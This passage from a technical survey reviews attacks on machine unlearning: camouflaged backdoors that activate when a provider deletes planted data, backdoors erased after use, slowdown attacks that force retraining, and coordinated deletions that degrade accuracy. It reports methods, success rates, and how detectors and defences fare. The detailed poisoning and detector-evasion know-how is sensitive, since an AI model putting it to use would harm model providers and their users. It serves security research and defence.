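Here x is the image, Δ is the trigger, and η is the noise, whose typical size is σ. Across four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack's average success rate was 17.89% with camouflage and 99.31% after SISA removed the camouflage. Three other image datasets gave similar results. The researchers expect approximate unlearning to work as well but did not test it.

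The noise seems to contribute little to the camouflage. Before deletion, the patch trigger's success rate was 17.70% with σ = 0.001 and 20.55% with σ = 0.00001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, saving the image in the usual 256 levels would remove most of the noise in either case. The camouflage probably comes mostly from the correct labels, which makes the attack even easier.

The attack in *ReVeil* requires less knowledge but more data. It uses five camouflage images for every poison image, and the amount of poison depends on the trigger. The patch takes 6 poison images per 100 clean ones. A trigger that subtly warps the whole image takes 60, so more than a third of the training set left after deletion comes from the attacker. With only one camouflage image per poison image, the patch still worked 63.40% of the time before deletion, so a provider would be much more likely to notice the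 backdoor.

### Forgetting clean images

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes UNCLEAN, an attack that strengthens a backdoor by asking the provider to unlearn clean images. A provider that inspected those images would find no poison. The attacker first poisons about 5% of the training data with a weak signal spread over several classes. The attack's success rate was 26.5% to 28.3% before the request. Afterward it rose to between 47.6% and 94.2%, depending on which of five approximate unlearning methods the provider used.

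According to *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, the clean images are the originals of the poisoned ones, and the attacker never submitted them for training. A provider that deletes only records the requester contributed would therefore refuse the request. The paper also reran UNCLEAN with correct labels on all planted images and the forget set limited to real training records. The success rate rose from 21.28% to 39.45% under gradient ascent and from 15.78% to 76.73% under SISA. A rival group chose these settings, so the results may understate what the attack can do.

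### Training the trigger and the camouflage together

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (July 2026) requires every planted image to be correctly labeled and every deleted image to be one the attacker contributed. The poison is made of altered images from the target class, and the camouflage is made of altered images from other classes. One neural network, called a generator, adds a trigger fitted to each image, and a second generator adds the camouflage.

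The attacker trains the generators by rehearsing the whole attack. In each round, the attacker trains a stand-in model on the planted data, unlearns some of the camouflage from it and updates both generators. The trigger generator improves when triggered images get their true labels before deletion and the target label afterwards. The camouflage generator minimises several quantities, including

1 + cos(g_c, g_bd)

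where g_c is the gradient of the loss on a camouflage image under its true label, and g_bd is the gradient on the same image with only the trigger, under the target label. The value is 0 when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so training on the camouflage then undoes what the poison teaches.

The poison made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and the camouflage 3%, or 1,500 images. The attacker had 250 of the camouflage images deleted. First-Order, an unlearning method that applies gradient ascent to the deleted images, raised the attack's success rate from 12.67% to 87.87%, but accuracy fell from 93.35% to 83.24%, enough to alarm most providers. PUMA gave a similar result, while SISA raised the success rate to 89.01% with almost no loss of accuracy.

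A large drop in accuracy could mean that unlearning simply damages the model, causing more mistakes of every kind, including the one the attacker wants. To check this, the researchers deleted 250 images in four different ways, always with the First-Order method.

| Training data | Images deleted | Success before | Success after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Random clean images | 3.93% | 7.29% | 86.29% |
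| Clean and poison | Random clean images | 60.72% | 83.64% | 85.65% |
| Clean, poison and camouflage | Clean originals of the camouflage | 12.67% | 36.78% | 86.84% |
| Clean, poison and camouflage | The camouflage itself | 12.67% | 87.87% | 83.24% |

Unlearning lowered the clean model's accuracy by more than 7 points, so most of the accuracy loss comes from the unlearning method and would also occur after an honest deletion request. That loss barely raised the backdoor's success rate in a model without poison. In the poisoned model, deleting the clean originals raised the success rate by 24 points, and deleting the camouflage raised it by 75. About a third of the increase therefore comes from unlearning any similar images, and the rest depends on deleting the camouflage.

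These controls do not show that the backdoor appears because the model has forgotten the camouflage. Gradient ascent may instead be training the backdoor into the model. Because g_c points roughly opposite to g_bd, ascent on the camouflage resembles an ordinary training step on triggered images with the attacker's label. As with Di and colleagues' camouflage, it may push the model further towards that label than retraining would.

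The controls do not include retraining without the 250 images, which would settle the question. Other results suggest that the backdoor would stay weak, since 1,250 camouflage images would remain for 500 poison images, a ratio of 2.5 to one. In a separate test, models trained with two or three camouflage images per poison image had success rates of 21.84% and 12.67% before any deletion. The 89.01% under SISA is therefore puzzling, because SISA retrains the affected models and should give a similarly low figure. The paper does not explain the difference.

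### Beyond image classifiers

The same pairing of poison and camouflage can work in other kinds of training. *BadFU* (2025) uses it in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a decision-making policy on recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards, called trajectories. Trajectories have no fixed labels to flip, so the attacker manipulates actions and rewards instead.

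Wang and colleagues tested two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The trigger sets six velocity readings to preset values. In the poison trajectories, the trigger appears with bad actions and high rewards. The camouflage trajectories have the same trigger and rewards but keep the original good actions. The attacker gets the bad actions from an agent trained on a tenth of the public data to earn as little reward as possible.

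Misclassification doesn't apply here, so the researchers measured how much reward the robot lost when the trigger appeared for up to 10 steps. Across two robots and three training algorithms, the average loss was 10.1% before deletion and 33.5% after the provider retrained without the camouflage. In the three settings tested, TrajDeleter, an approximate deletion method, produced 69% to 91% of the increase in lost reward that retraining did.

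Some failures are not visible in the averages. With Hopper and the algorithm IQL, the trigger reduced the robot's reward by 26.0% before deletion, which Wang and colleagues count as a failure of concealment under any stricter limit. With Hopper and the algorithm BCQ, the loss before deletion was 19.2%, which is also poorly concealed. For Walker2d with BCQ, the loss went from −6.2% to 33.1% after deletion, but mostly because the retrained robot performed much better without the trigger. Its reward under the trigger hardly changed, from 1,822 to 1,777. In one test with a trigger that fired every 50 steps, deletion reduced the loss from 34.6% to 1.8%, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

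Deleting the same number of clean trajectories had much less effect than deleting the camouflage. For Hopper with TD3+BC, the trigger reduced the reward by 173 before deletion, 244 after deleting clean data and 934 after deleting the camouflage. The experiments were not a true black-box test, because Wang and colleagues chose the mix of poison and camouflage separately for each setting and trained the bad agent with the victim's own algorithm.

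The table compares the five attacks. The success columns give the attack success rate for the image attacks and the average share of reward lost for UBA-ORL.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Data planted | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBA-Inf, by Huang and colleagues (patch trigger, CIFAR-10) | Similar data, stand-in model | 1.6% to 3% | 12.3% to 21.9% | Retraining 100%, SISA 99.9% or more, PUMA 80.4%, GBU 83.6% |
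| *ReVeil* (average of four triggers, CIFAR-10) | Own data only | 6 to 60 images per 100 clean ones | 17.9% | SISA 99.3% |
| UNCLEAN, by Arazzi and colleagues | Clean originals of the poisoned images | About 5%, all poison | 26.5% to 28.3% | Five approximate methods, 47.6% to 94.2% |
| *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (CIFAR-10) | Similar data, stand-in models for training and unlearning | 4% | 8.9% to 13.7% | SISA 89.0%, PUMA 87.0%, First-Order 87.9% |
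| UBA-ORL, by Wang and colleagues | A tenth of the public data, bad agent | 10%, or 15% in one setting | 10.1% | Retraining 33.5%, TrajDeleter 25.1% to 33.4% in three settings |

### Deleting the backdoor after use

An attacker can also use deletion to remove a backdoor. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, designed one that works from the start and disappears when the attacker has some of the poisoned data deleted. Investigators who examined the model afterwards would find nothing abnormal.

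The attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 correctly labelled images, and later asks for 250 of them to be deleted. A generator learns a trigger that works before this deletion and fails after it. A change to the trigger that helps one of these aims tends to hurt the other. Song and colleagues reduced the conflict by fixing in advance which images the attacker would delete and by removing part of the component of one aim's gradient that opposed the other's. With these measures, the trigger's success rate fell from 98.36% before deletion to 25.12% after it. Without them, the rate after deletion was 68.60%.

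UnrollSGD, another approximate method, lowered the success rate from 97.33% to 0.11% when the attacker had trained the generator against it. But accuracy also fell from 94.21% to 83.29%, which would draw attention to a model the attacker wanted to look normal.

The erasure probably depends on the unlearning being imperfect. After the deletion, 2,250 poison images remain, about 4.5% of the training set. In the same study, poisoning 3% of the data gave a success rate of 89.93%, so a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data should still contain the backdoor. Song and colleagues tested only approximate methods. An investigator could also find the remaining poison in the provider's dataset.

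### Would a backdoor detector catch it?

Many detectors look for signs that a trigger controls the model's answers, and these signs are weak while the camouflage is in place. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that pushes images into that class, and it flags the class if this change is unusually small. Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 scored −4.82, well below the detection threshold of −2, but the score was −0.75 with their camouflage. Two other scanners, Pixel-Backdoor and AEVA, also missed the camouflaged backdoor.

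Detectors worked better when the attacker used less camouflage. In *ReVeil*, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Beatrix all detected the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 when the attacker planted one camouflage image per poison image, but all three missed it when the attacker planted four. An attacker who can plant enough data can therefore pass these checks, but a provider can make this harder by limiting how much data each contributor supplies.

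Filtering the training data before release also did poorly. Huang and colleagues tried three filters that look for suspicious images. Spectre and ABL found about 10% of the poison, and D-BR found at most about 30%. After filtering with Spectre or D-BR, the attack's success rate still exceeded 85% once the camouflage was deleted.

Testing the model again after each deletion works better, because the backdoor is then active. Neural Cleanse flagged the patch backdoor after retraining, PUMA and GBU, while Pixel-Backdoor and AEVA flagged it only after retraining. A provider could also repair the model by fine-tuning it on clean data or by pruning neurons that clean images rarely activate. Either repair, made after deletion, cut the patch backdoor's success rate to about 12% or less while keeping accuracy above 90%. When the repairs were made before deletion, the attack still succeeded 70% to 88%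 of the time after approximate unlearning on CIFAR-10. Exact unlearning discards earlier repairs because it retrains the model on data that still contains the poison.

But an attacker can choose a trigger that survives these defenses. When Huang and colleagues replaced the patch with Narcissus, a clean-label trigger that resembles features of the target class, all three scanners missed the backdoor after deletion. The repairs left its success rate between 83% and 91% after retraining and between 50% and 56% after approximate unlearning.

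Other studies also give reason not to rely on a single check. Arazzi and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and a detector called Cognitive Distillation failed against UNCLEAN, while a repair method, I-BAU, partly worked. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* tested STRIP, which overlays a suspicious input with clean images and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. STRIP could not reliably separate triggered inputs from clean ones before or after deletion. Pruning removed the active backdoor only with a large loss of accuracy. The study did not test Neural Cleanse or any other scanner that searches for the trigger.

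Providers can also screen deletion requests. Zhang and colleagues proposed two tests, one based on how uncertain the model is about the images in a request and one on how much SISA's separate models disagree about them. Huang and colleagues set the uncertainty test so that it wrongly rejected 10% of clean images, and their attack on CIFAR-10 still had a 73.20% success rate after retraining. The disagreement test cut the attack's success rate on road signs to 1.68% with three shards, but the rate was 55.40% with five. On CIFAR-10 with three shards, it was 92.09%.

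Wang and colleagues suggest auditing how a model responds to triggers immediately before and after each deletion, but leave the audit's design to future work. The provider does not know the trigger, so it cannot measure the attack success rate directly. It could compare scanner scores instead, and the patch backdoor's change from −0.75 to −4.82 would stand out. With Narcissus, the score after retraining was 0.02, so the same comparison would show nothing unusual. Running scanners after every request also takes a lot of computation, as Huang and colleagues point out, though a provider that handles deletions in batches would need to scan only once per batch.

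## Can requests be made so costly that unlearning saves nothing?

A slowdown attack reduces the computation that unlearning saves over retraining. Unlike camouflage and backdoor attacks, it mostly leaves the model's answers unchanged. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, built one against Guo and colleagues' certified unlearning method for linear models. The attacker plants records that look ordinary and later requests their deletion. Each deletion brings the provider much closer to a full retraining than an honest one would.

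### An error allowance that runs out

The Newton step in Guo and colleagues' method leaves a small error, and the random term in the training loss hides it only while it stays small. The provider therefore keeps a running upper limit on the error, β, which starts at zero and grows with every deletion:

β ← β + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

Here Δθ is the Newton step's change to the parameters, X is a matrix with one row for each remaining record, and γ is a constant that limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. The double bars denote size. Because Δθ appears twice, a deletion that moves the parameters twice as far adds four times as much to β.

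The provider retrains from scratch, and resets β to zero, whenever β exceeds

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

where ε and δ are the two numbers in the certificate and σ sets the size of the random term. In most of their experiments, Marchant and colleagues used ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and σ = 10, which gives a threshold of about 2.28.

The rule keeps the certificate valid whatever records people delete, but it does not limit how often the provider retrains. Marchant and colleagues measure this with the retrain interval, the number of deletions the provider handles with quick updates before its first full retraining. In their main test the interval was 132 without an attack, so an average deletion used about 0.017 of the 2.28.

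### Building records that are expensive to delete

The attacker looks for a planted set P that will add as much as possible to β when the provider deletes it:

maximise over P: C(θ̂, P) = ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖
where θ̂ is the model trained on the clean data plus P

This is a bilevel problem like the one Di and colleagues faced, since changing a planted record also changes the trained model. But a linear model is quick to train, so the attacker can refit it during the search. The attacker starts from real records and leaves their labels unchanged. In each round, the attacker shifts the features in the direction that raises C, then pulls each record back to within a set distance of the original. Ten rounds gave good results.

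Two substitutes for C save the attacker time. The first is ‖Δθ‖ alone, which avoids calculations over the whole dataset. The second is the size of the planted records' gradient, which also avoids the Hessian. This works because ‖Δθ‖ can be at most that gradient's size divided by λ(n − 1), where n is the number of training records and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. The attacker can also fit the model once, on clean data, and ignore the planted records' effect on it. The table gives the retrain interval and the time to craft the attack for each choice, on the dataset where the interval was 132 without an attack.

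| Quantity maximised | Model refitted during the search | Model fitted once on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective C | 6.96 deletions, 39.2 s | 7.08 deletions, 24.4 s |
| Size of the parameter change | 7.98 deletions, 29.0 s | 8.15 deletions, 8.72 s |
| Size of the gradient | 16.34 deletions, 23.1 s | 19.21 deletions, 3.54 s |

Marchant and colleagues mostly used the second quantity and fitted the model once, which gave up about one deletion of the interval but cut crafting time by more than three quarters.

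### How much sooner the provider retrains

The experiments used logistic regression on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Binary-MNIST (only the 3s and 8s), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and HAR (sensor signals from six human activities). The attacker had the planted records deleted one at a time. Each reported number is an average over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Records planted | Accuracy | Interval without attack | Interval with attack | Reduction |
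|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-MNIST | 20 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 | 93.8% |
| MNIST | 40 | 86.7% | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 75.6% | 119 | 38.9 | 67.5% |
| HAR | 20 | 83.8% | 42.2 | 8.95 | 78.8% |

On MNIST, the attack used only 40 planted images, less than 0.1% of the 60,000 training images, while Di and colleagues' camouflage attack altered at least 1.2% of CIFAR-10 in most settings. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so a provider that monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack.

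In some settings the interval fell to zero. On Binary-MNIST with σ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the provider could handle 5.8 honest deletions before retraining, but an attacker's request to delete a single planted image triggered retraining immediately.

Close inspection might reveal the altered images. In most experiments, the pixel changes in each image could total 39.2, with each pixel running from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn 39 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The attack was weaker when Marchant and colleagues limited the change to each pixel separately. The Binary-MNIST interval was 82.2 with a limit of 0.05 per pixel and 48.9 with a limit of 0.1. Di and colleagues mostly used a limit between these, 16 levels out of 255, or about 0.06. With no limit the interval was 3.54, but the images no longer looked like digits.

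### Attackers without the training data

These results assume a white-box attacker, who can see the other users' training data and everything about the model except the random term. Marchant and colleagues also tested a grey-box attacker, who knows the model's design but has to craft the planted images from substitute data. The loss of access made almost no difference. On MNIST the interval was 19.0 with substitute data and 18.5 with the real data, and on Binary-MNIST it was 7.88 and 8.15.

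However, the substitute data was the test set of the same dataset, so it had the same source and format as the training set. An outsider who had to collect similar records independently would probably do worse, and the experiments do not show by how much.

### What the extra retraining costs

The retrain interval covers only the time up to the first retraining. To measure how often retraining happens over a longer period, Marchant and colleagues planted 500 records and had all of them deleted. On Binary-MNIST, 0.656% of deletions triggered a retraining without the attack and 7.69% with it, or roughly 3 retrainings compared with 38. The share rose from 1.27% to 4.43% on MNIST, from 0.778% to 2.18% on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.37% to 9.37% on HAR. The attack became somewhat more effective as the deletions went on, probably because the attacker had planned it on a model trained without the planted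 records, and the provider's model grew more like that one as the records were deleted.

Guo and colleagues found that a full retraining takes about a thousand times as long as a quick update. If the same ratio holds here, the average Binary-MNIST deletion takes as long as 7.6 quick updates without the attack and 78 with it, compared with 1,000 for retraining after every request. The attack would therefore cut unlearning's speedup over retraining from a factor of about 130 to about 13.

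In the worst long-run result, with σ = 1 and λ = 0.001, the share of deletions that triggered retraining rose from 5.65% to 53.6%. By the same calculation, unlearning goes from 17 times as fast as retraining after every deletion to less than twice as fast. In the setting where the interval fell to zero, 37.8% of the 500 deletions triggered retraining, so even there the provider kept some of the saving.

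The absolute damage today is probably small, because the method under attack covers linear models, which are quick to train. If certified methods reach large neural networks, each forced retraining will take far more compute, but a larger training set will also make the model less sensitive to any one planted record. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

### Spreading requests across SISA's shards

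SISA has no error allowance to use up, but an attacker can choose which shards to hit. Suppose that a provider with 20 shards collects 20 deletion requests and processes them together. If the records fall in shards at random, a given shard escapes all 20 requests with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The number of shards that need retraining is then on average

20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

An attacker who knows how records are assigned to shards, and has one record in each, can make the provider retrain all 20 shards by requesting deletion of those records. The records need no special preparation.

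Slicing widens the gap between random requests and an attacker's. The provider can usually restart a shard from a saved copy, so a random batch takes less computation than retraining 12.8 full shards. Under Bourtoule and colleagues' model of retraining time, the random batch of 20 takes about 48% as long as a full retraining, which is close to what they measured for 18 deletions. If the attacker's records are in the first slice of every shard, no saved copy predates them, and the provider has to repeat all of the training.

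Knowing which shard holds each record helps an attacker less if the provider processes each request as it arrives. Every deletion then retrains one shard, so 20 requests cause 20 shard retrainings whether or not they come from an attacker. The attacker's only remaining advantage is choosing which slices to delete records from.

A provider can make the attack harder by assigning records to shards at random and keeping the assignment secret. An attacker who doesn't know the assignment must delete about 72 records on average to reach all 20 shards. But enough honest requests have the same effect. Sixty random deletions in one batch reach about 19 of the 20 shards, which explains the limit of about three requests per shard.

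Bourtoule and colleagues propose a refinement of SISA that groups the users most likely to request deletion into a few small shards. In a simulation with three imagined countries, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. The users least likely to request deletion go into the largest shards, so an attacker who could pass as one of them would force the retrainings that take the most computation.

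*IDSISA* (2026) speeds up retraining through distillation, using the models of unaffected shards as teachers for the model being retrained. If shard A's model was a teacher for shard B's, a later deletion from A requires retraining B as well. These dependencies build up over successive requests, and in the worst case one request requires retraining every shard. An attacker could look for shards whose models were teachers for many others. The provider can prevent long chains by never using a retrained model as a teacher, but then fewer teachers remain after each retraining.

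*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a system that keeps several models per shard, trained on the slices in different orders. After a deletion, the provider switches to a model that never used the affected slice. The paper evaluates such systems by their deletion rate, the expected number of deletions before the provider must retrain from scratch. This average is a poor guide to how many deletions an attacker who picks the slices would need. With 20 shards of four slices each, 80 deletions, one in each slice, would always be enough to use up every saved model.

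### Costly deletions from a random forest

An attacker may be able to slow unlearning without planting any data. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) describes an exact unlearning method for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each node of a tree splits the records by comparing one feature with a threshold. The provider stores counts at every node, so after a deletion it can check whether the split is still the best one. If it is, the provider only updates the counts; otherwise, it rebuilds the part of the tree below that node.

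Brophy and Lowd compared random deletions with deletions by an adversary who examines 1,000 random records each time and picks the one that forces the most rebuilding of the model's trees. Across 14 datasets, unlearning was on average 257 times faster than retraining for random deletions and 52 times faster for the adversary's. A real requester would need to know the structure of the trees and have many records to choose from to do the same. In theory, a deletion that changes the first split in every tree takes as much computation as retraining, although Brophy and Lowd consider this very unlikely.

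As a remedy, they also tested choosing the splits near the top of each tree at random. Nodes there hold the most records and take the most work to rebuild, but a random split hardly depends on the data and rarely needs to change. In the version with the most random splits, the average speed-up was 1,272 for random deletions and 263 against the adversary, so this forest handled deletions as fast under attack as the ordinary forest did without one. Its error rate was typically within 1 percentage point of the ordinary forest's.

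### Methods that take the same time for any record

The attack by Marchant and colleagues works only if the running time of unlearning depends on the data. Linear regression, naive Bayes (a simple classifier that works from counts) and nearest-neighbour classifiers are immune because the provider can compute the exact result of a deletion with a fixed formula. Some approximate methods for deep networks are also immune because the provider sets the number of steps in advance.

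If the unlearning method runs for a fixed number of steps, the attacker may do a different kind of damage. Marchant and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that planted records could prevent the method from erasing them properly or leave the model in an unpredictable state. The provider would then use the normal amount of computation on unlearning that had failed, and might not find out.

A certified method with a fixed running time may also be slow on every request. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) presents a thought experiment about certified procedures that ignore how the provider trained the model and run for a preset number of steps. Their guarantee must hold from any starting point, including a useless model, so the procedure must be able to turn a useless model into one about as good as a retrained model. That takes roughly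 as many steps as retraining. The paper does not claim a strict impossibility, because the argument assumes that reaching slightly worse performance takes about as long as reaching the original level.

A provider can instead accept a variable running time and limit how often the slow case occurs. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) uses training algorithms whose output distribution barely changes when one record changes. If each request has at most a probability ρ of triggering a recomputation, then k requests trigger at most 4kρ recomputations on average. With ρ = 0.01, 500 requests would trigger at most 20 on average. Planted records cannot raise ρ because the stability has to hold for every dataset. This argument does not cover requesters who choose their deletions adaptively.

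*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows why some limit of this kind is necessary. Its bound on unlearning time grows with how far the best model can move when the provider removes the most influential records. Unlearning even a single record can take longer than retraining if that record is unlike the rest of the data. The paper proposes a version of gradient descent that is robust to unusual records and so spreads the computation over many deletions.

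### What counter-measures cost

A provider that uses certified removal can defend itself with more regularisation, which makes each record matter less, or with a larger random term, which raises the threshold for β. Marchant and colleagues varied both on Binary-MNIST.

| Random term σ | Regularisation λ | Accuracy | Interval without attack | Interval with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.58 | 0.07 |
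| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 512 |

The strongest settings, σ = 10 and λ = 0.01, defend against the attack. The provider could process 512 hostile deletions before retraining, compared with 5.8 honest ones in the most accurate setting. But accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.6%, which more than doubles the number of mistakes. A larger random term lowers accuracy only slightly when regularisation is strong. At λ = 0.001, raising σ from 1 to 10 increased the interval between retrainings under attack from 0.22 to 8.15 deletions and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. At the weakest regularisation, the same change lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, and the provider had to retrain after the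 first deletion even without an attacker.

Telling 3s from 8s is an easy task, and these defences could reduce accuracy more on a harder one. Training on more data gives some of the same protection without the loss of accuracy, but a provider cannot always collect more.

The provider could also refuse to train on records with an unusually large influence on the model, since the attack works by inflating influence. With a threshold of 2.28, a provider that excluded every record whose deletion would add more than 0.05 to β could expect to handle about 45 hostile deletions before retraining, assuming that a record's contribution changes little as other deletions go through. But some honest records are also influential, and excluding them would remove information the model needs. Marchant and colleagues mention this problem but did not test a filter, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. They expect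 general anomaly detection to struggle, because small changes to genuine records are hard to spot.

If the provider added the same amount to β for every deletion, an attacker could not inflate it. Guo and colleagues proved such a bound, which does not depend on the data, but it is too loose in practice because it treats every honest deletion as the worst possible one. Batching and rate limits could also reduce the number of retrainings, whatever method the provider uses.

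Few researchers have followed up on the slowdown attack. Liu and colleagues' survey of threats cites a single paper on it, and *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes only the work of Marchant and colleagues. A search for slowdown attacks on certified unlearning or SISA from 2025 and 2026 found no new ones, and no defence built specifically against them. Recent work on hostile requests has mostly concerned the model's behaviour. For example, *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) proposes a defence against requests that aim to make the model perform as badly as possible, but it does not protect the provider's computing budget.

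## How much harm can a choice of genuine deletions do?

Requesters can damage a model by choosing which genuine records to have deleted, without planting any data. A model retrained on less data usually performs worse, but Jasiorski and colleagues found that the choice of records can degrade a classifier significantly even without an advanced attack. The harm depends on how many records the requesters control, how much they know about the rest of the training data, and whether they want to lower overall accuracy or change the answer to one input.

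### Requesters who coordinate and requesters who don't

Cianfarani and Cohen represent a requester as a rule that picks the next record to delete, up to k deletions. They study the worst case, in which the requester tries to raise the model's error rate as much as possible.

An individual requester represents many people who each decide alone, such as participants in a medical study who don't know who else took part. Each person computes a score from their own record and the published model, using a rule fixed before anyone has seen the training data, and the person with the highest score requests deletion first. The definition forbids tied scores, because a tie-breaking rule could be chosen to let individuals act as a group. A collective requester can use the whole training set, as the members of an organisation might if they pooled their records.

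To compare the two, Cianfarani and Cohen built a learning problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The data consists of m groups. All records in a group are identical and share a label, 0 or 1, which a coin flip decides. Group i makes up a share p_i of the inputs that the model will meet in use. The number of its copies in the training set, n_i, varies at random around an expected value. Because nothing links one group's label to another's, the best possible model memorises every label it has seen and guesses the rest. It is wrong half the time on a group it has never seen, so its error rate is

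½ · Σ p_i, summed over the groups with no copy in the training set

The model can learn a group's label from one copy. If the training set holds 100 copies, deleting 99 of them doesn't change the error rate, but deleting the last one raises it by p_i/2.

The requester therefore has to decide which groups to erase completely. This is the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the items with the highest total value that fit in a bag of limited capacity. Each group is an item with weight n_i and value p_i, and the capacity is k. A collective requester knows all the weights and can find the best set given enough computing time. Individuals know how common each group is in general, but they learn how many copies the training set holds only after erasing all of them.

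### The value of coordination

Suppose the inputs fall into two equally common groups, the training set has about 1,000 records, and the requesters can delete 500. Each group then has about 500 records and is about as likely to have more than 500 as fewer. The requesters can erase a group only if it has at most 500 records, and they can almost never erase both. If they erase one, the model guesses on half of its inputs and gets half of those wrong, which is an error rate of 25%.

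| Copies in the training set | Probability | Error after coordinated requests | Error after individual requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups have at most 500 | 1/4 | 25% | 25% |
| Only one group has at most 500 | 1/2 | 25% | 12.5% on average |
| Both groups have more than 500 | 1/4 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 18.75% | 12.5% |

Coordination helps only when the deletion budget is large enough to erase one group but not the other. Coordinated requesters know which group is smaller and delete it. Requesters acting alone have to guess, and half the time they use the whole budget on a group that is too large to erase. As the dataset grows, the ratio of average damage with coordination to average damage without it approaches 3/2.

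Deleting 500 of the 1,000 records at random would almost certainly leave copies of both groups and do no harm. A provider that tested its unlearning service only with random deletions, as many researchers do, would see no loss in accuracy.

Individuals can do slightly more damage by watching the published model between requests, as adaptive requesters do. When its accuracy drops, they know that a group is gone and how many deletions that took. Cianfarani and Cohen found an example with two large groups, a smaller one, about 50 records and a budget of 40 deletions. Individuals who used this information could turn to the small group if the first large one used up too much of the budget. They did about 1.064 times as much expected damage as those who followed the best fixed order. Both 3/2 and 1.064 are lower bounds, and nobody has established how large either advantage can be.

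If the provider retrains from scratch, coordinated requesters gain nothing by watching the model change between requests, because the final model depends only on which records are missing. They can work out the best set to delete before sending the first request.

### Deleting the most valuable images

Nobody can compute the best set for a real image dataset, so Cianfarani and Cohen used a shortcut from research on what each training record is worth. The Shapley value of record j is

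φ_j = (1/n) · Σ_S [h(S ∪ {j}) − h(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where n is the number of records, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out j, C(n−1, |S|) counts the subsets of the same size as S, and h(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S. In other words, it is the average amount that the record adds to accuracy when it joins the others. The Shapley requester deletes the most valuable records first.

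They trained a ResNet-18 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, then deleted 9,000 of them (36%) in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. Exact Shapley values would require training a model on every subset of the data, so they calculated the values for a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the network's internal features. The original model's accuracy was about 88%. After all 9,000 deletions, it was 83.2% when the images were chosen at random and 81.6% when they were deleted in Shapley order. When the requester recalculated the values after every batch, accuracy fell to 62.7%. These are averages over four trials.

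They also tried two deletion orders that people with ordinary motives might produce. One began with the people whose images the model classified most confidently, and the other with the people most exposed to membership inference. Both did about as much damage as random deletion, so requests made out of real concern about privacy may harm a model no more than random ones.

Coordinated requesters who find the best set to delete provably gain nothing from watching. The Shapley requester does not find the best set, and it gains a lot from recalculating because its values go out of date. An image may have little value while several similar images remain and a lot once they are gone. Cianfarani and Cohen show the problem with three records, one from group A (a third of all inputs) and two from group B (the other two thirds). Each record has a Shapley value of 1/6, so a requester with a single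 deletion picks one of the three at random. Only deleting the A record does any damage, because deleting a B record leaves the other one in place.

Recalculating should not require the provider's help. A group that held the training data could simulate the deletions, retrain its own copy of the model after each batch, and then request all 9,000 deletions at once. Hiding the intermediate models would therefore do little to stop the group.

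Individuals acting without coordination did much less damage. Cianfarani and Cohen simulated them by calculating each image's value from a separate sample of 25,000 images. Deleting images in the resulting order did less damage than random deletion, which they attribute to the noise from using only one sample. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people who don't coordinate can do more harm than random deletion.

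The damage also depended on the unlearning method. Relabel, which fine-tunes the model after giving the deleted images random labels, produced results similar to retraining. SCRUB trains the model to match its earlier outputs on the remaining images but not on the deleted ones. With SCRUB, the requester who calculated Shapley values once did no visible damage, and the one who recalculated them did much less damage than with retraining. But SCRUB may only postpone the loss, because the next model the provider trains from scratch will also lack the 9,000 images.

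The experiments covered one network and one dataset. Few groups could delete more than a third of a provider's data. Cianfarani and Cohen also did not let the provider respond, for example by collecting new data to replace the deleted data. In their two-group problem, one new record from the erased group would restore all the lost accuracy.

### Changing one prediction

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer does not need to lower overall accuracy. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, gave the attacker access to some of the genuine training records and full knowledge of the model. The attacker gives each accessible record p a weight ω_p, which is 1 to delete it and 0 to keep it, and solves

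minimise over ω: L_adv(θ_u(ω))

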